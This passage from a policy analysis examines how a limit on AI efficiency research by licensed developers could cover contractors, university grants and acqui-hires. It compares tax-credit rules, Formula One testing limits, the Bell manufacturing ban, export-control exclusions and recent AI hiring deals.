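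The two regulations also attribute some research to neither company. If payment depends on success and the researcher keeps no substantial rights, neither may claim the credit. This gap does no harm in a tax law, because companies want the credit and so have a reason to avoid the gap. Under a research limit, a developer would instead try to use the gap, since it could obtain exclusive rights to an efficiency method without the research being attributed to anyone.

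Rights alone are also an unreliable test of whose research it is. In the Federal Circuit's *Lockheed Martin Corporation v. United States* (2000), the government could use the company's technical data and pass it to others. The court still held that Lockheed Martin had substantial rights, because it could use the results in its own business without paying for them. That reasoning makes sense for deciding whether a researcher kept something of value, but using it to attribute research could attribute the same work to every company with a free licence.

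Ownership of a contractor's work can change without any change in the work itself. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Smith v. Commissioner* (2026), an architecture firm had a contract worth about $298 million to design three towers in Dubai. If the client cancelled during the first design phase, the firm would keep the intellectual property. After that phase, ownership would pass to the client on payment. The parties later called off the project and agreed that the firm would keep the copyright. Whether a research limit covers a project must be clear before the work starts, so the limit should depend on the rights the parties expect at that point, and a later amendment to the contract should not undo the developer's link to the research.

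*Smith* also shows how much litigation these tests can produce. The dispute was about research done between 2008 and 2010, and the court examined each of six contracts. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Denies Taxpayers' Regulatory Challenge But Partially Strikes Down IRS's Application* reports that the architects kept substantial rights in four projects and none in the other two. None of the contracts made payment depend on success, even though the architects needed the client's approval to move from one phase to the next. The accounting firm KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) describes the decision as part of a trend that makes it harder for professional firms to show that their clients did not fund their research.

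A tax authority can also count only part of a payment, whereas a prohibition has to cover the whole project or none of it. If a contract reimburses $200 of costs and adds $100 for success, only the $200 is payment for research under the regulation, and 65 percent of that, or $130, counts towards the credit.

Tax claims would still give a regulator some useful evidence. A developer that claims the tax credit for a contractor's efficiency research has told the government that it bore the risk and had a right to the results.

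### Outside testing in Formula One

Formula One has a rule similar in structure to a limit on licensed developers. The sport's governing body, the FIA, limits how much aerodynamic testing each team may do in wind tunnels and computer simulations. The limits apply to the teams in the championship, so a team has a reason to get test results from someone else.

In 2015, Ferrari was subject to Formula One's limits on aerodynamic testing, but Haas, which was due to join the championship the next year, was not. A partnership between the two let Haas use Ferrari's wind tunnel. Motorsport Week's *FIA amends aero testing rules for new entrants* (2015) reports that rivals suspected Ferrari of benefiting from Haas's unlimited testing. When Mercedes asked for a ruling, the stewards who judge such disputes found no evidence that anyone had broken the rules as people then understood them. They recommended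 that the limits apply to a new team as soon as the FIA accepts its application.

The stewards also dealt with companies that do not race. According to Motorsport.com's *FIA rules team collusion on aerodynamic testing not allowed* (2015), a team may not acquire aerodynamic parts from an outside firm unless the testing behind them counts towards the team's own quota, even if the firm claims to have designed the parts for its own purposes.

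The current rules, in the FIA's *Section F* (2026), contain the same idea. Restricted testing includes work by a team, its associates and their contractors, as well as work by an outside body "for its own purposes and subsequently providing the results of its work" to a team. All of this work counts against the team's limits as if the team had done it. At the start of the year, the team that won the previous championship is allowed 224 wind-tunnel runs in each testing period, 70 percent of the standard 320. If an outside firm made 50 runs for itself and then gave the results to that team, the team would have 174 left. The runs would also have to take place in the one wind tunnel the team had nominated.

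Under this wording, work counts as the team's once the results reach the team, regardless of who took the risk, who owns the results or why the firm did the work. This avoids the problems of the tax credit.

Formula One's rule on outside test results would work differently in a research ban. A team that receives outside results can deduct the tests from its allowance, but a licensed developer would have no allowance for covered research, so it could comply only by refusing the results. The rule would then ban developers from receiving methods, including finished techniques they had no part in creating. A legislature should decide on such a ban openly instead of hiding it in the definition of a contractor.

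Another weakness of the comparison is that a firm that tests Formula One cars can guess who will want the results, because they are of little use outside the sport. But almost any organisation that trains AI models could use an efficiency method, so a firm that develops one may not know who its customers will be.

Elsewhere in the same document, the FIA uses a narrower test, based on whether a team directs the work. Teams must close their factories for about two weeks in the summer. During that time, a team may not "instruct a third-party supplier" to do prohibited design or production work for it. The team must tell its suppliers the dates and must not make any agreement intended to get round the closure. A supplier may keep its wind tunnel running for another team that is not closed at the time, or for a project unrelated to the sport.

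The FIA also lets teams improve their simulation methods, provided they use car designs more than 30 months old or a design that the FIA supplies to everyone. It plans to revise the limits on simulation periodically as the methods improve. A comparable AI rule would let efficiency research continue and adjust the cap as efficiency improves.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the possible tests to the spun-off team and five harder cases. In each case, the developer has a licence and the outsider does not. The chip maker pays for its own engineers, and the environment supplier receives a fee only for work the developer accepts.

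| Outsider | Does the developer direct the work? | Does it bear the cost of failure? | May it use the results? | Did the work begin for its benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spun-off team, paid only for success | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chip maker tuning software for one developer | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Supplier of training environments made to order | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consultant giving a day's advice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
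| Entrants for a prize open to all | Sets the goal only | No | If the prize rules say so | Partly |
| Firm using the developer's model for its own research | No | No | Not normally | No |

The consultant has the strongest link to the developer on every test, yet a contract for a day's advice is probably the least worrying one in the table. A link to the developer matters only if the outsider is doing covered research, and the drafter has to decide separately what research is covered.

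A chip maker's engineers often adapt its software to a large customer's models. Much of this work makes the chips finish the same operations sooner. That saves time and electricity but doesn't weaken a cap that counts operations, so this kind of rule wouldn't cover it. The rule would cover research that finds a way to skip half the operations without harming the model. If the developer asked for that research and approved the plan, it should count as the developer's own, even though the chip maker paid for it in the hope of selling more chips. It should not count as the developer's if the chip maker chose the project and offers the software to all its customers.

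Some contractors supply training environments, which are simulated tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, that a model practises and is scored on. Better environments can let a model learn more from the same compute, so a broad definition of efficiency research might cover all of these suppliers' work. A more sensible rule would treat an environment as a product. The supplier would do covered research only if the developer asked it to find out which designs reduce the compute needed, for example by training many small models on different versions.

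The tax regulation counts support services as well as research. In the IRS examples, software to analyse a company's results and a temporary secretary who types laboratory reports both count, but an accountant who keeps the project's books does not. A research limit rarely needs to cover support services, because a developer whose own staff do covered research is already breaking the rule. Support work matters when a developer splits one project among several firms so that no single contract looks like efficiency research. The rule should therefore treat contracts with a common objective as one project.

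A consultant who spends a day explaining known techniques has done no new research. If the consultant helps the developer's staff design an experiment on efficiency, the staff are conducting covered research themselves, so no test is needed to attribute the research to the developer. Exempting short contracts would be a mistake, because a developer could avoid the rules by hiring a different consultant every day.

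Consultants can also carry recent findings from one client to another. The Formula One stewards ruled that nobody who does aerodynamic work for a team may pass information from tests run under that team's quota to another team's employees or consultants. They also required "gardening leave", time away from such work, before an outside firm's aerodynamic staff could join a team. A similar waiting period might suit a consultant who has just finished efficiency research for an unlicensed firm, but it would be excessive for one who gives general advice.

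Suppose a developer offers a $1 million prize to the first person who halves the compute needed to train a standard model. The developer sets the objective, but it doesn't choose the entrants, supply their chips or have the power to stop them. Under the tax rules, it is buying a result. Under the British clause, it might have "caused" all the research, including that of hundreds of losing entrants whose names it never learns. Holding the developer responsible for each of those projects makes little sense. The statute should instead prohibit the offer itself, with words such as "or offer a reward for covered research". The regulator would then have to prove only one public act, and the prohibition would not apply to the entrants.

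An unlicensed firm might pay for ordinary access to a licensed developer's AI model and have it propose and test efficiency methods. The firm chooses the project, takes the risk and keeps the results. On a literal reading, though, the developer might be "conducting" the research, because its model does much of the work on the developer's own computers. The British clause makes the question harder because it lists the allocation of computing power as evidence of influence.

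A customer's ordinary access to a developer's service should not make the customer's research count as the developer's. Otherwise the developer would have to inspect every customer's work and refuse service to firms whose research is lawful. The research should count as the developer's if the developer gives a chosen firm free or early access in return for its findings. The tax regulation helps here because its eCFR text counts the market value of property, as well as cash, as funding. The developer may also have records of a customer's work on its servers. A rule that leaves the customer's research unrestricted should forbid the developer to search those records for efficiency methods.

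### How far the test should extend

Much of the burden of a wide test would fall on companies that the rule was supposed to leave free. Suppose five licensed developers buy chips from the same manufacturer, and each materially influences its research. The manufacturer's efficiency research would then count as research by all five. They would have to stop buying its chips or insist that it end the research. If the research ended, hospitals and small firms that use the manufacturer's software would lose the improvements. Although the rule would formally apply only to licensed developers, commercial pressure would extend it to most of the supply chain.

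Under a narrow test, a developer could continue its efficiency research largely unchanged by sending it to contractors. The regulator would also know less about the work, since the contractors hold no licence and may have no duty to report. But a contractor without large clusters can't easily show that a method works at full scale, and a developer may not want to share its training code with a firm that could sell what it learns to a rival. Neither obstacle would much affect the spun-off team, because its members already know the code and the developer can lend them the chips.

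The best compromise is probably to combine direction with advance payment:

> Covered research is the licensed developer's own if, before the research is complete, the developer sets or approves its technical objectives, or agrees to pay for the research or its results, and in either case expects to receive the results.

"Pay" should include success fees, repayable advances and free use of chips or models. It should exclude the normal price of goods and services that a supplier offers to customers generally. The developer should be liable only if it knew, or should have known from its dealings with the outsider, that the work was covered research.

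This wording covers the spun-off team whether the developer pays it monthly or only if it succeeds. It covers the chip maker that removes operations at one developer's request, but not the one that improves its software for everyone. University grants need separate treatment, because a developer may pay for research without choosing the topic or getting special rights to the results.

The wording doesn't cover a firm that does efficiency research at its own risk, with no promise from any developer, and then offers the finished method for sale. Five rich developers may be a large enough market to attract investors to such a firm. An attribution test could cover the firm only by treating its hope of a sale as a contract.

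## University research paid for by developers

Professors normally publish what they find, so asking whether the developer expects to receive the results is a poor test for university research. A developer that gives a laboratory $100,000 can expect to read its papers, but so can rivals that gave nothing. If the laboratory then finds a method that halves the compute needed for training, the payment matters only if it bought something beyond access to the published paper, such as a say in the topic, an early look at the results, or an experiment too large for the university to run by itself.

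The sums developers pay for university research are fairly small. American universities spent $3.96 billion on research in computer and information sciences in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. Businesses supplied $188 million (4.8 percent), the federal government about $2.6 billion, and the universities themselves $857 million. The figures don't separate AI from the rest of computer science, or AI developers from other businesses. They also leave out work in engineering and statistics departments, and may miss donated computing.

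### From gifts to sponsored agreements

Of the ways a developer can fund university research, an unrestricted gift gives it the least control. The laboratory may spend the money as it likes, and the donor has no right to the results. Google's Research Scholar Program and the Amazon Research Awards have funded professors this way in recent years. But professors apply with a research proposal, and the company chooses among the applicants. A developer that picks fifty proposals on cheaper training therefore influences what universities study, even if it attaches no conditions to the gifts.

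A laboratory's accounts rarely show what a gift paid for. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million a year, including $100,000 from a developer, and spends $200,000 on efficiency research. The developer may have paid for anywhere from none to half of that research. Dividing the gift in proportion to the laboratory's spending would assign $20,000 to it, but that is an accounting convention and doesn't show that the research depended on the gift.

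A fellowship supports a person, usually a doctoral student, who may change topic halfway through. The student's tie to the developer is closer if one of the developer's scientists helps supervise the thesis. Any research the student does as a summer intern at the developer is research by the developer's staff.

Credits let researchers use a company's computers or models without paying. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered credits worth up to $1,000 for using its models, enough to study how a model behaves but not to train a large one. Bigger donations of computing power can matter more than money. Suppose a laboratory owns 64 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 30 days they can perform:

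64 × 4 × 10^14 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7 × 10^22 operations

With 2,000 such chips on loan from a developer, the laboratory could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in the same time, roughly thirty times as many. A method that works on small models may fail on large ones, so the loan might allow the laboratory to turn an interesting idea into a method that a developer can trust.

A developer that gives a topic-specific grant says what it wants studied, although the professor who receives it may still publish freely. A joint appointment gives the developer part of a professor's working week. A sponsored research agreement usually sets out a programme of work, and may give the sponsor the right to review papers before publication or an option to license any patents.

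The table applies four possible rules to these ties, assuming that the laboratory does covered research with the developer's support and eventually publishes it.

| Tie | Ban on assisting | Ban on funding | Test based on direction | Test based on private access to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Yes | Disputed | Only if the developer selected the project | No |
| Fellowship | Yes | Yes | Only if a company scientist steers the thesis | No |
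| Computing or model credits | Yes | Only if funding includes help in kind | Only if the developer approves the experiments | Only if it can see the work on its servers |
| Grant for a chosen topic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joint appointment | Yes | Disputed, if the university pays for its own share of the professor's time | Usually | Usually |
| Sponsored agreement with review or a patent option | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

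Joint appointments are the hardest to regulate. A professor who works for a developer on Mondays and Tuesdays does the developer's research on those days. But an idea the professor has on Thursday may draw heavily on Tuesday's meeting, and timesheets won't record that. If the ban also covered the professor's university work, it would restrict students who have never worked for the company. It would be simpler to make professors choose. A person employed by a licensed developer to work on training methods should not lead covered research at a university at the same time, but could keep a joint appointment in another subject.

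### The treaty's clause on assistance

Article VIII, paragraph 3 of the draft treaty has the widest wording available for these ties. In the version that If Anyone Builds It publishes, no party may "assist, encourage, or share" banned research. The paragraph gives funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration as examples, and the word "including" before the list means that other kinds of help count too.

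The treaty's parties are states, so the clause restrains research councils, ministries and probably public universities. The treaty already requires states to prevent private organisations from doing banned research, so the clause only reinforces a prohibition on the research itself. For example, a professor who loses a government grant can't lawfully continue banned research with a donor's money.

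If a legislature replaced "No Party" with "No licensed developer" and "Banned Research" with "covered research", the professor's work would be lawful and only the developer's help would be an offence. The professor could continue with the same funding from a charity, a government or an unlicensed company. The clause would also need its own definition of the research, because one that covers only what developers do themselves would exclude university research.

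The verbs would also mean different things for a company than for a state. "Hosting" suggests giving banned research a home in a public laboratory when applied to a state, but for a technology company it could mean storing a professor's code on a public website or renting out servers. "Providing controlled tools or chips" could cover a cloud company's ordinary sales to universities if its corporate group held a licence. "Facilitating collaboration" might include paying for a conference dinner where two efficiency researchers meet. A ban on "teaching" would stop an employee from giving a guest lecture on training methods found in textbooks.

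None of the verbs requires the developer to get anything back. That makes sense in a treaty meant to stop the knowledge from existing, but a rule on licensed developers only aims to keep them from getting round their own limit. Covering funding, procuring, supervising and supplying large amounts of computing power serves that aim. The rule could leave out encouraging, teaching, publishing and most kinds of hosting.

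The treaty's list of restricted subjects would also be a poor fit for universities. It includes general improvements in efficiency and training methods designed for widely available or consumer hardware. Academics have good reason to work on such methods, because that is often the only hardware they have. A legislature that copied the list would cut developers off from much of the research that universities do best.

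Article VIII lets researchers and organisations ask the treaty's research division where the boundaries lie, and the division has to respond. That part is worth keeping. A licensing regulator could likewise give a ruling before a grant begins, so that neither the company nor the professor would have to guess where the boundaries lie.

### Exemptions for academic research

The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, through which New York institutions share computing power, and does not limit that exemption to research.

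In a transparency law, this exemption frees a university from paperwork if it trains a frontier model. A limit on licensed developers wouldn't apply to the university anyway. The developer that paid for the work is not a college, so it would remain liable under any rule that treated the research as its own. A developer's lawyers might reply that "nothing in this article" applies to academic research, whoever pays. If a court agreed, developers could avoid the limit by moving their whole efficiency programme to universities.

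The exemption also applies only to universities in New York, so the same grant would not be exempt if it went to a university in Massachusetts or to an independent research institute. The Act does not define "academic research", and the phrase could include a confidential project for a sponsor. A research limit should instead state which kinds of support a developer may give, and to whom.

ControlAI's British bill takes nearly the opposite approach: it has no academic exemption, so its offences apply to universities too. Anyone accused of intentionally developing superintelligence, or of helping to, cannot argue in defence that the work was an adjunct to other research, that they meant well or that they followed a voluntary code of practice, and an individual who is convicted could go to prison for life.

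These exclusions apply only to the intentional offence. Recklessness is a separate offence, for which a court must consider how far the accused could foresee the risk and what precautions they took. The bill also requires ministers to set up a scheme for people to report accidental results without fear of prosecution.

Suppose a university laboratory uses a developer's grant to train a model that reads medical scans, and in the process a student finds a general method that halves training compute. New York's wording would protect the university but leave the developer's position unclear. Under a research limit with the British wording, the medical purpose would be irrelevant, but it would still matter whether anyone had intended to do efficiency research.

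Neither result seems right for the developer, so the rule should depend on what it knew when it made or renewed each commitment. When it made the first grant, it could not have known what the student would find, and punishing it for the discovery would discourage grants for medical AI. If it then offered a second grant to develop the method, it would know what it was paying for.

### An exclusion that depends on openness

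American export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad or to foreign nationals, contain the best-known protection for university research. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the controls don't apply to the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

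A company can fund the whole project without losing the exclusion, as long as the researchers remain free to publish. The company may review a paper solely to protect patent rights, if this delays publication only temporarily. It may also check that the paper doesn't reveal confidential information it supplied. The exclusion no longer applies if the company has a right to approve or refuse publication. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), for example, tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if a sponsor has to approve publication.

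The test is attractive because a university can apply it by reading the contract. It would separate most gifts and fellowships from secret contract research. But export controls and compute caps have different aims. Export law can exempt published research partly because controls do little good once everyone has the information, whereas under a compute cap, publication gives the method to every licensed developer at once.

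The exclusion would also let sponsors gain some private advantages. The regulation sets no time limit on temporary publication delays. If a sponsor has 60 days to review a paper for patents, its engineers could try the method two months before anyone else. An option on the patent need not restrict publication, so the research could still qualify for the exclusion while the sponsor gains the right to stop its competitors from using the method.

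Research that loses the exclusion because of a restriction can regain it once the restriction ends. If a research limit worked the same way, a developer could keep a method to itself for eighteen months, release it, and then describe the project as open research. The regulator should therefore judge the agreement as it stood when the work took place.

Publishing results openly should not be a complete defence, but it helps distinguish an ordinary donor from a developer that is buying research. A drafter could treat any right to delay the results, or to see or use them before the public does, as a sign of buying research, even if the contract calls the payment a gift.

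### Funding conditions in biology

Limits on funding can restrict university research without a general ban, as they do in biology. On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or other biological agent more dangerous in specified ways. The policy replaces one from 2024. The National Institutes of Health announced it to grant holders a week later in a notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. Until they do, an earlier suspension of federally funded work that might fall into this category continues.

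The policy sets conditions on the money that universities already receive. Lead researchers must state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent body reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a proposal doesn't meet the definition each year. If a federally funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous gain-of-function research, the lead researcher must stop the work at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

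Its reach over private money is more limited. A university that takes federal life-science funds must look for dangerous work funded by other donors and report it once a year. An institution that takes no federal money is only strongly encouraged to follow similar procedures, and warned that not doing so may affect its chances of funding later. The United States Government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research, and all funding of it by American organisations, would require further legislation.

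A similar condition could help enforce an AI rule. The federal government pays for about two thirds of university computer science research, so few large departments could refuse its terms. Key personnel on federally funded biology projects must already disclose outside support for their research, including help in kind. If universities had to report developers' grants, credits and joint appointments in the same way, the regulator could compare their reports with the developers' records.

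A condition that barred universities from accepting a developer's money would restrict the people an actor-based rule is meant to leave free. Reporting is a much lighter burden, and the ban itself can apply only to the licence holder.

The biology definition is harder to apply to efficiency research. It covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result, and review begins at a lower level of risk, where experts would expect the result with a "non-trivial likelihood". Much machine learning research has a non-trivial chance of reducing training compute, even if that is not its purpose. For efficiency research, the rule should cover only projects that seek to reduce training compute.

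### The ban on manufacturing by the Bell companies

The closest precedent comes from the break-up of the American telephone monopoly. In 1982, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies, known as the Bell operating companies. The settlement, a court order called a consent decree, barred those companies from manufacturing telephone equipment "directly or through any affiliated enterprise". The ban applied only to them because its purpose was to stop local monopolies from favouring their own products.

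The parties soon disagreed about whether "manufacture" included research. AT&T complained to the Justice Department in April 1985 that several Bell companies were designing equipment. The department did nothing for two years and then reported that the word was too uncertain to enforce. In December 1987, Judge Harold Greene ruled that the ban covered design and development as well as production. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Limits Right of Baby Bell Firms to Manufacture* reported that the companies could still do design and engineering for their own networks.

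Tech Monitor listed some plans the ruling threatened. US West was setting up a research centre in Colorado for 1,500 people. Ameritech, the Bell company based in Chicago, had commissioned David Systems to develop a local computer network in return for royalties on its sales.

In *United States v. Western Electric Company* (1990), the D.C. Circuit upheld the ruling. The court found that the word "manufacture" itself implied design and development, and that the parties' stated purpose removed any doubt. AT&T's alleged abuses had centred on design and development, and a Bell company that controlled the design could hire somebody else to build the product. The ban also covered software integral to the equipment, but not software related mainly to running the local network.

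The second appeal was about outside funding. Ameritech wanted to pay independent firms to do all the design work on new products, in return for royalties on sales to third parties. The Justice Department argued that a firm was an "affiliated enterprise" only if the Bell company owned at least 5 percent of it or had operational influence over it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (1993) disagreed and held that the ban covered any arrangement that gave a Bell company "a direct and continuing share in the revenues" of a prohibited business.

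The trial judge had used a broader test, based on whether the Bell company would have the incentive and ability to harm competition. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test because companies could not tell in advance which contracts it covered. The court also thought the test might discourage harmless agreements, such as long supply contracts. A test based on revenue was easier to apply. The judges sent back the question of whether Ameritech deserved a waiver, since its plan might pose little risk to competition. Ameritech had first asked in June 1988 and still had no final answer after five and a half years, which is longer than many university grants last.

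For universities, the revenue test would exempt gifts and open grants but cover agreements that gave the developer royalties. That suited a decree about competition in equipment sales, but it would be wrong for a compute cap, because a developer gains from using a method whether or not it earns royalties. The equivalent test for a compute cap would be whether the developer has a continuing share in the results, such as early access or a patent option.

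The trial judge's reasoning about influence applies more easily to university research. He thought that a company that provides much of a small manufacturer's money, and may provide more later, has great influence over its decisions even without owning shares. A professor whose laboratory depends on one developer's yearly gift is in much the same position as that manufacturer. The developer may not need to attach conditions to the gift if everyone in the laboratory knows which topics it likes.

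Congress later relaxed the ban. An earlier bill, described in the U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Equipment Research and Manufacturing Competition Act of 1991* (1991), would have let the Bell companies research, design and manufacture equipment. Its supporters cited American competitiveness, jobs and technological leadership, and AI developers would be sure to cite them too. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 added section 273 to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. This section let a Bell company manufacture equipment once the federal regulator had authorised it to offer long-distance service. Even before that authorisation, the company could do research related to manufacturing, collaborate closely with manufacturers on design, and make royalty agreements with them.

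Section 273 kept the decree's definition of manufacturing and made exceptions to it, so the courts' broad reading survived. But the exceptions show that Congress thought research and royalties were safe enough to allow before manufacturing itself. An efficiency limit can't make the same exception, because it restricts the research itself. It can make Judge Greene's simpler distinction between work on the company's permitted business and work on the prohibited one.

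The Bell cases show that American law can forbid particular companies to pay for research that others may do freely. They also suggest that such a ban needs a determined enforcer. The Justice Department argued for reading the ban more narrowly, on software in 1990 and on funding in 1993, and the request for a ruling on design work came from AT&T, by then a competitor. Rival AI developers might likewise report one another, but they may also share an interest in a weak rule.

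### A rule for university support

These precedents point towards a rule that leaves ordinary donations alone and covers support that gives the developer control, early results or a very large experiment:

> A licensed developer shall not knowingly support covered research at a university if the developer chooses the project or approves its aims, supplies more than the permitted amount of computing power, or may delay the results or see or use them before the public can or on better terms.

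Gifts to a department would remain lawful, as would fellowships whose holders chose their own topics. A gift that followed a competition for proposals would count as funding covered research if the developer chose a project because it promised cheaper training. Small computing credits would be allowed, but a loan of 2,000 chips for a project known to be about efficiency probably would not. Topic-specific grants for covered research would be unlawful even if the professor published everything, because otherwise a developer could still run its research programme through universities as long as it gave up secrecy.

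The word "knowingly" matters more for universities than for contractors. Without it, the law would give developers a reason to supervise university research, even though it is meant to limit their influence over research. A cautious developer would forbid efficiency research as a condition of every gift, and then ask for reports to check that the laboratory had complied.

### Objections from universities and the courts

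Academic freedom includes the freedom to choose a research topic, and under the rule a professor who wants to study efficient training would lose a willing sponsor. The professor could still do the work, publish it and look for money elsewhere. This makes the rule meaningfully different from a content-based ban, but being free to look elsewhere would not help a professor whose experiment needs more chips than any other sponsor can provide. Developers could still pay for research on other topics, so some professors would probably change subject to get that funding.

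The constitutional objection is more serious in the United States. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing while letting others, including researchers, use them. The Court objected that the law singled out a kind of speech and particular speakers. A rule that allowed everyone except licensed developers to support efficiency research could face the same objection. A developer could also argue that research delivered as software is speech, since the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

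The government could reply that it was regulating experiments and payments, and that licensed developers differ from everyone else because they have enough chips to turn a method into a frontier model. The Supreme Court accepted a similar reason for treating one company differently in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law aimed at TikTok because of its foreign control and the data it collected. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court also upheld a ban on training and advising foreign terrorist groups, even where the advice concerned lawful activities. Both cases involved foreign adversaries or terrorism, so they offer limited support for a law about grants to American professors.

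No court has ruled on a limit like this one, and the outcome would probably depend on which activities it bans. A ban on teaching or publishing restricts speech directly, while a ban on lending chips for a training experiment is much closer to ordinary regulation of conduct. A ban on funding research falls somewhere between the two. The Bell precedent is weaker here than it looks, because AT&T agreed to its ban in a settlement, and a legislature could not assume that a company consents to lose its speech rights by applying for a licence.

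In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could not require American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of receiving its money for work against AIDS. A funding condition that controlled what universities did with private money might fail for a similar reason. A duty to report that money would be easier to defend.

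Developers also pay for safety research, and some of it overlaps with efficiency research. A professor who studies how a model works internally may discover that half of its parts do nothing useful. Leaving them out could make the next model cheaper to train. If developers feared that any such finding would put their licences at risk, they might stop funding this kind of safety research.

A purpose test would protect most of this work, since the project did not seek to reduce training compute. An exception could cover research "principally related" to testing, understanding or controlling AI systems, wording suggested by the D.C. Circuit's distinction between kinds of software. The New York State Senate's text also offers a useful model, since it doesn't count giving outsiders access to a model mainly to evaluate it as deployment. Developers would try to describe efficiency projects as safety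 research, so the exception should not let them see efficiency findings early.

A shared fund would remove more of the developers' influence. New York will charge large developers a proportional share of the cost of the office that supervises them. A legislature could use the same kind of levy to pay for safety research and have an independent panel choose the projects, so that no developer could use a safety grant to steer a laboratory towards its own needs. Developers could no longer support the professors they thought best, and the panel might know less about current models than the developers do.

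The last objection is that the rule would achieve little because universities could replace the money. An increase of about 7 percent in federal funding for computer science would cover everything that businesses now provide. *Higher education R&D expenditures*, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, shows that total spending in the field rose by $341 million between 2023 and 2024, nearly twice the whole business contribution. If other sponsors funded the work, the professor would find the same method and publish it, and the developer could read it without having paid.

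If other funders can easily replace a developer's grant, restricting it does less harm to academic freedom but also achieves less. There may therefore be little reason to restrict grants for small projects. Computing power is harder to replace, because a charity can more easily give $100,000 than find thousands of idle chips. If a legislature wanted only one restriction on developers' support for universities, it should limit loans of large amounts of computing power for efficiency experiments.

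## Acquired teams and licensed techniques

Tests of whether a licensed developer directed or paid for research don't cover a start-up that finds an efficiency method at its own risk. The developer can later acquire both the method and the team that discovered it. By then the research is done, so a rule can only restrict the transfer.

### What the developer obtains

A developer can obtain legal rights to a method, the code and records that describe it, or the knowledge of the people who found it. The structure of the deal determines which of these it gets.

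| Deal | Legal rights | Code and records | Knowledge in people's heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Stay with the start-up, which the developer now owns | Stay with the start-up | Staff keep their jobs at the start-up |
| Asset purchase | Pass to the developer if the contract lists them | Pass if the contract lists them | Passes only if staff move too |
| Team hire with a technology licence | The start-up keeps ownership and the developer gets permission | Pass if the licence includes them | Passes with the people hired |
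| Patent licence | The developer gets permission to use the invention | Not normally | Not normally |
| Know-how licence | The developer gets permission to use the secret | Usually | Partly, through training and advice |
| Joint venture | As the partners agree | As the partners agree | Spreads while the staff work together |

If a licensed developer acquires a start-up by buying its shares, the start-up becomes a subsidiary. A rule against efficiency research that covers the developer's subsidiaries would then stop the start-up from doing new research of that kind, but it would not settle whether the developer may use a method the start-up already has.

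Researchers who change jobs may take their general skills with them, but their old employer can sue if they use its trade secrets. A developer that hires a whole team therefore usually wants a licence from the old employer, or at least a promise not to sue. The licence may transfer very little information, since someone who understands an efficiency method can often rewrite the code from memory.

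A patent has to describe the invention publicly, but using the invention without a licence is an infringement. A licence therefore usually gives the developer permission rather than new information. The description normally stays secret for about 18 months after the application, so an early licence can provide both.

### Four deals that were not purchases

In several large AI deals, the buyer hired some of a start-up's staff and licensed its technology, and the start-up continued without them. Such a deal is called an acqui-hire if its main purpose is to hire staff. The prices in the table come from press reports.

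| Deal | Date | Who moved | Licence | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | Almost all the staff, including two founders | Non-exclusive | About $650 million |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Both founders and some researchers | Non-exclusive | About $2.7 billion |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | Non-exclusive | About $2.4 billion |
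| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | The founder, the president and other staff | Non-exclusive | About $20 billion |

American merger law helps explain this structure. Companies must notify the government before they buy shares or assets above a certain value. An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset, but non-exclusive licences and job offers generally don't. The authorities can still investigate a deal that didn't require notification, but the staff may already have moved by the time they start.

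A research limit should treat exclusive and non-exclusive licences alike. The distinction makes sense in competition law, where the concern is that a buyer will keep something from its rivals. But a developer that wants to get more from the compute it is allowed under a cap only needs to be able to use the method, and a non-exclusive licence is enough for that.

Only some of these deals would matter under a compute cap. Groq designs chips that run trained models quickly, and a faster chip does not reduce the number of operations in a training run. Windsurf made a programming tool. Inflection and Character.AI trained their own models, so their researchers probably knew some unpublished ways to save compute.

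Most of the staff of Character.AI and Windsurf stayed behind, and within days another company, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf. A rule that applied only when a developer hired most of a company's employees would cover neither deal. If five people in a company of 200 discovered the efficiency method, the rule should depend on how many of those five the developer hires.

### Inflection and the merger authorities

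The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in Britain, had to decide whether Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection employees counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered an acqui-hire of this kind before. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) gives the fullest public account of how such a deal works, although the published version leaves out the prices.

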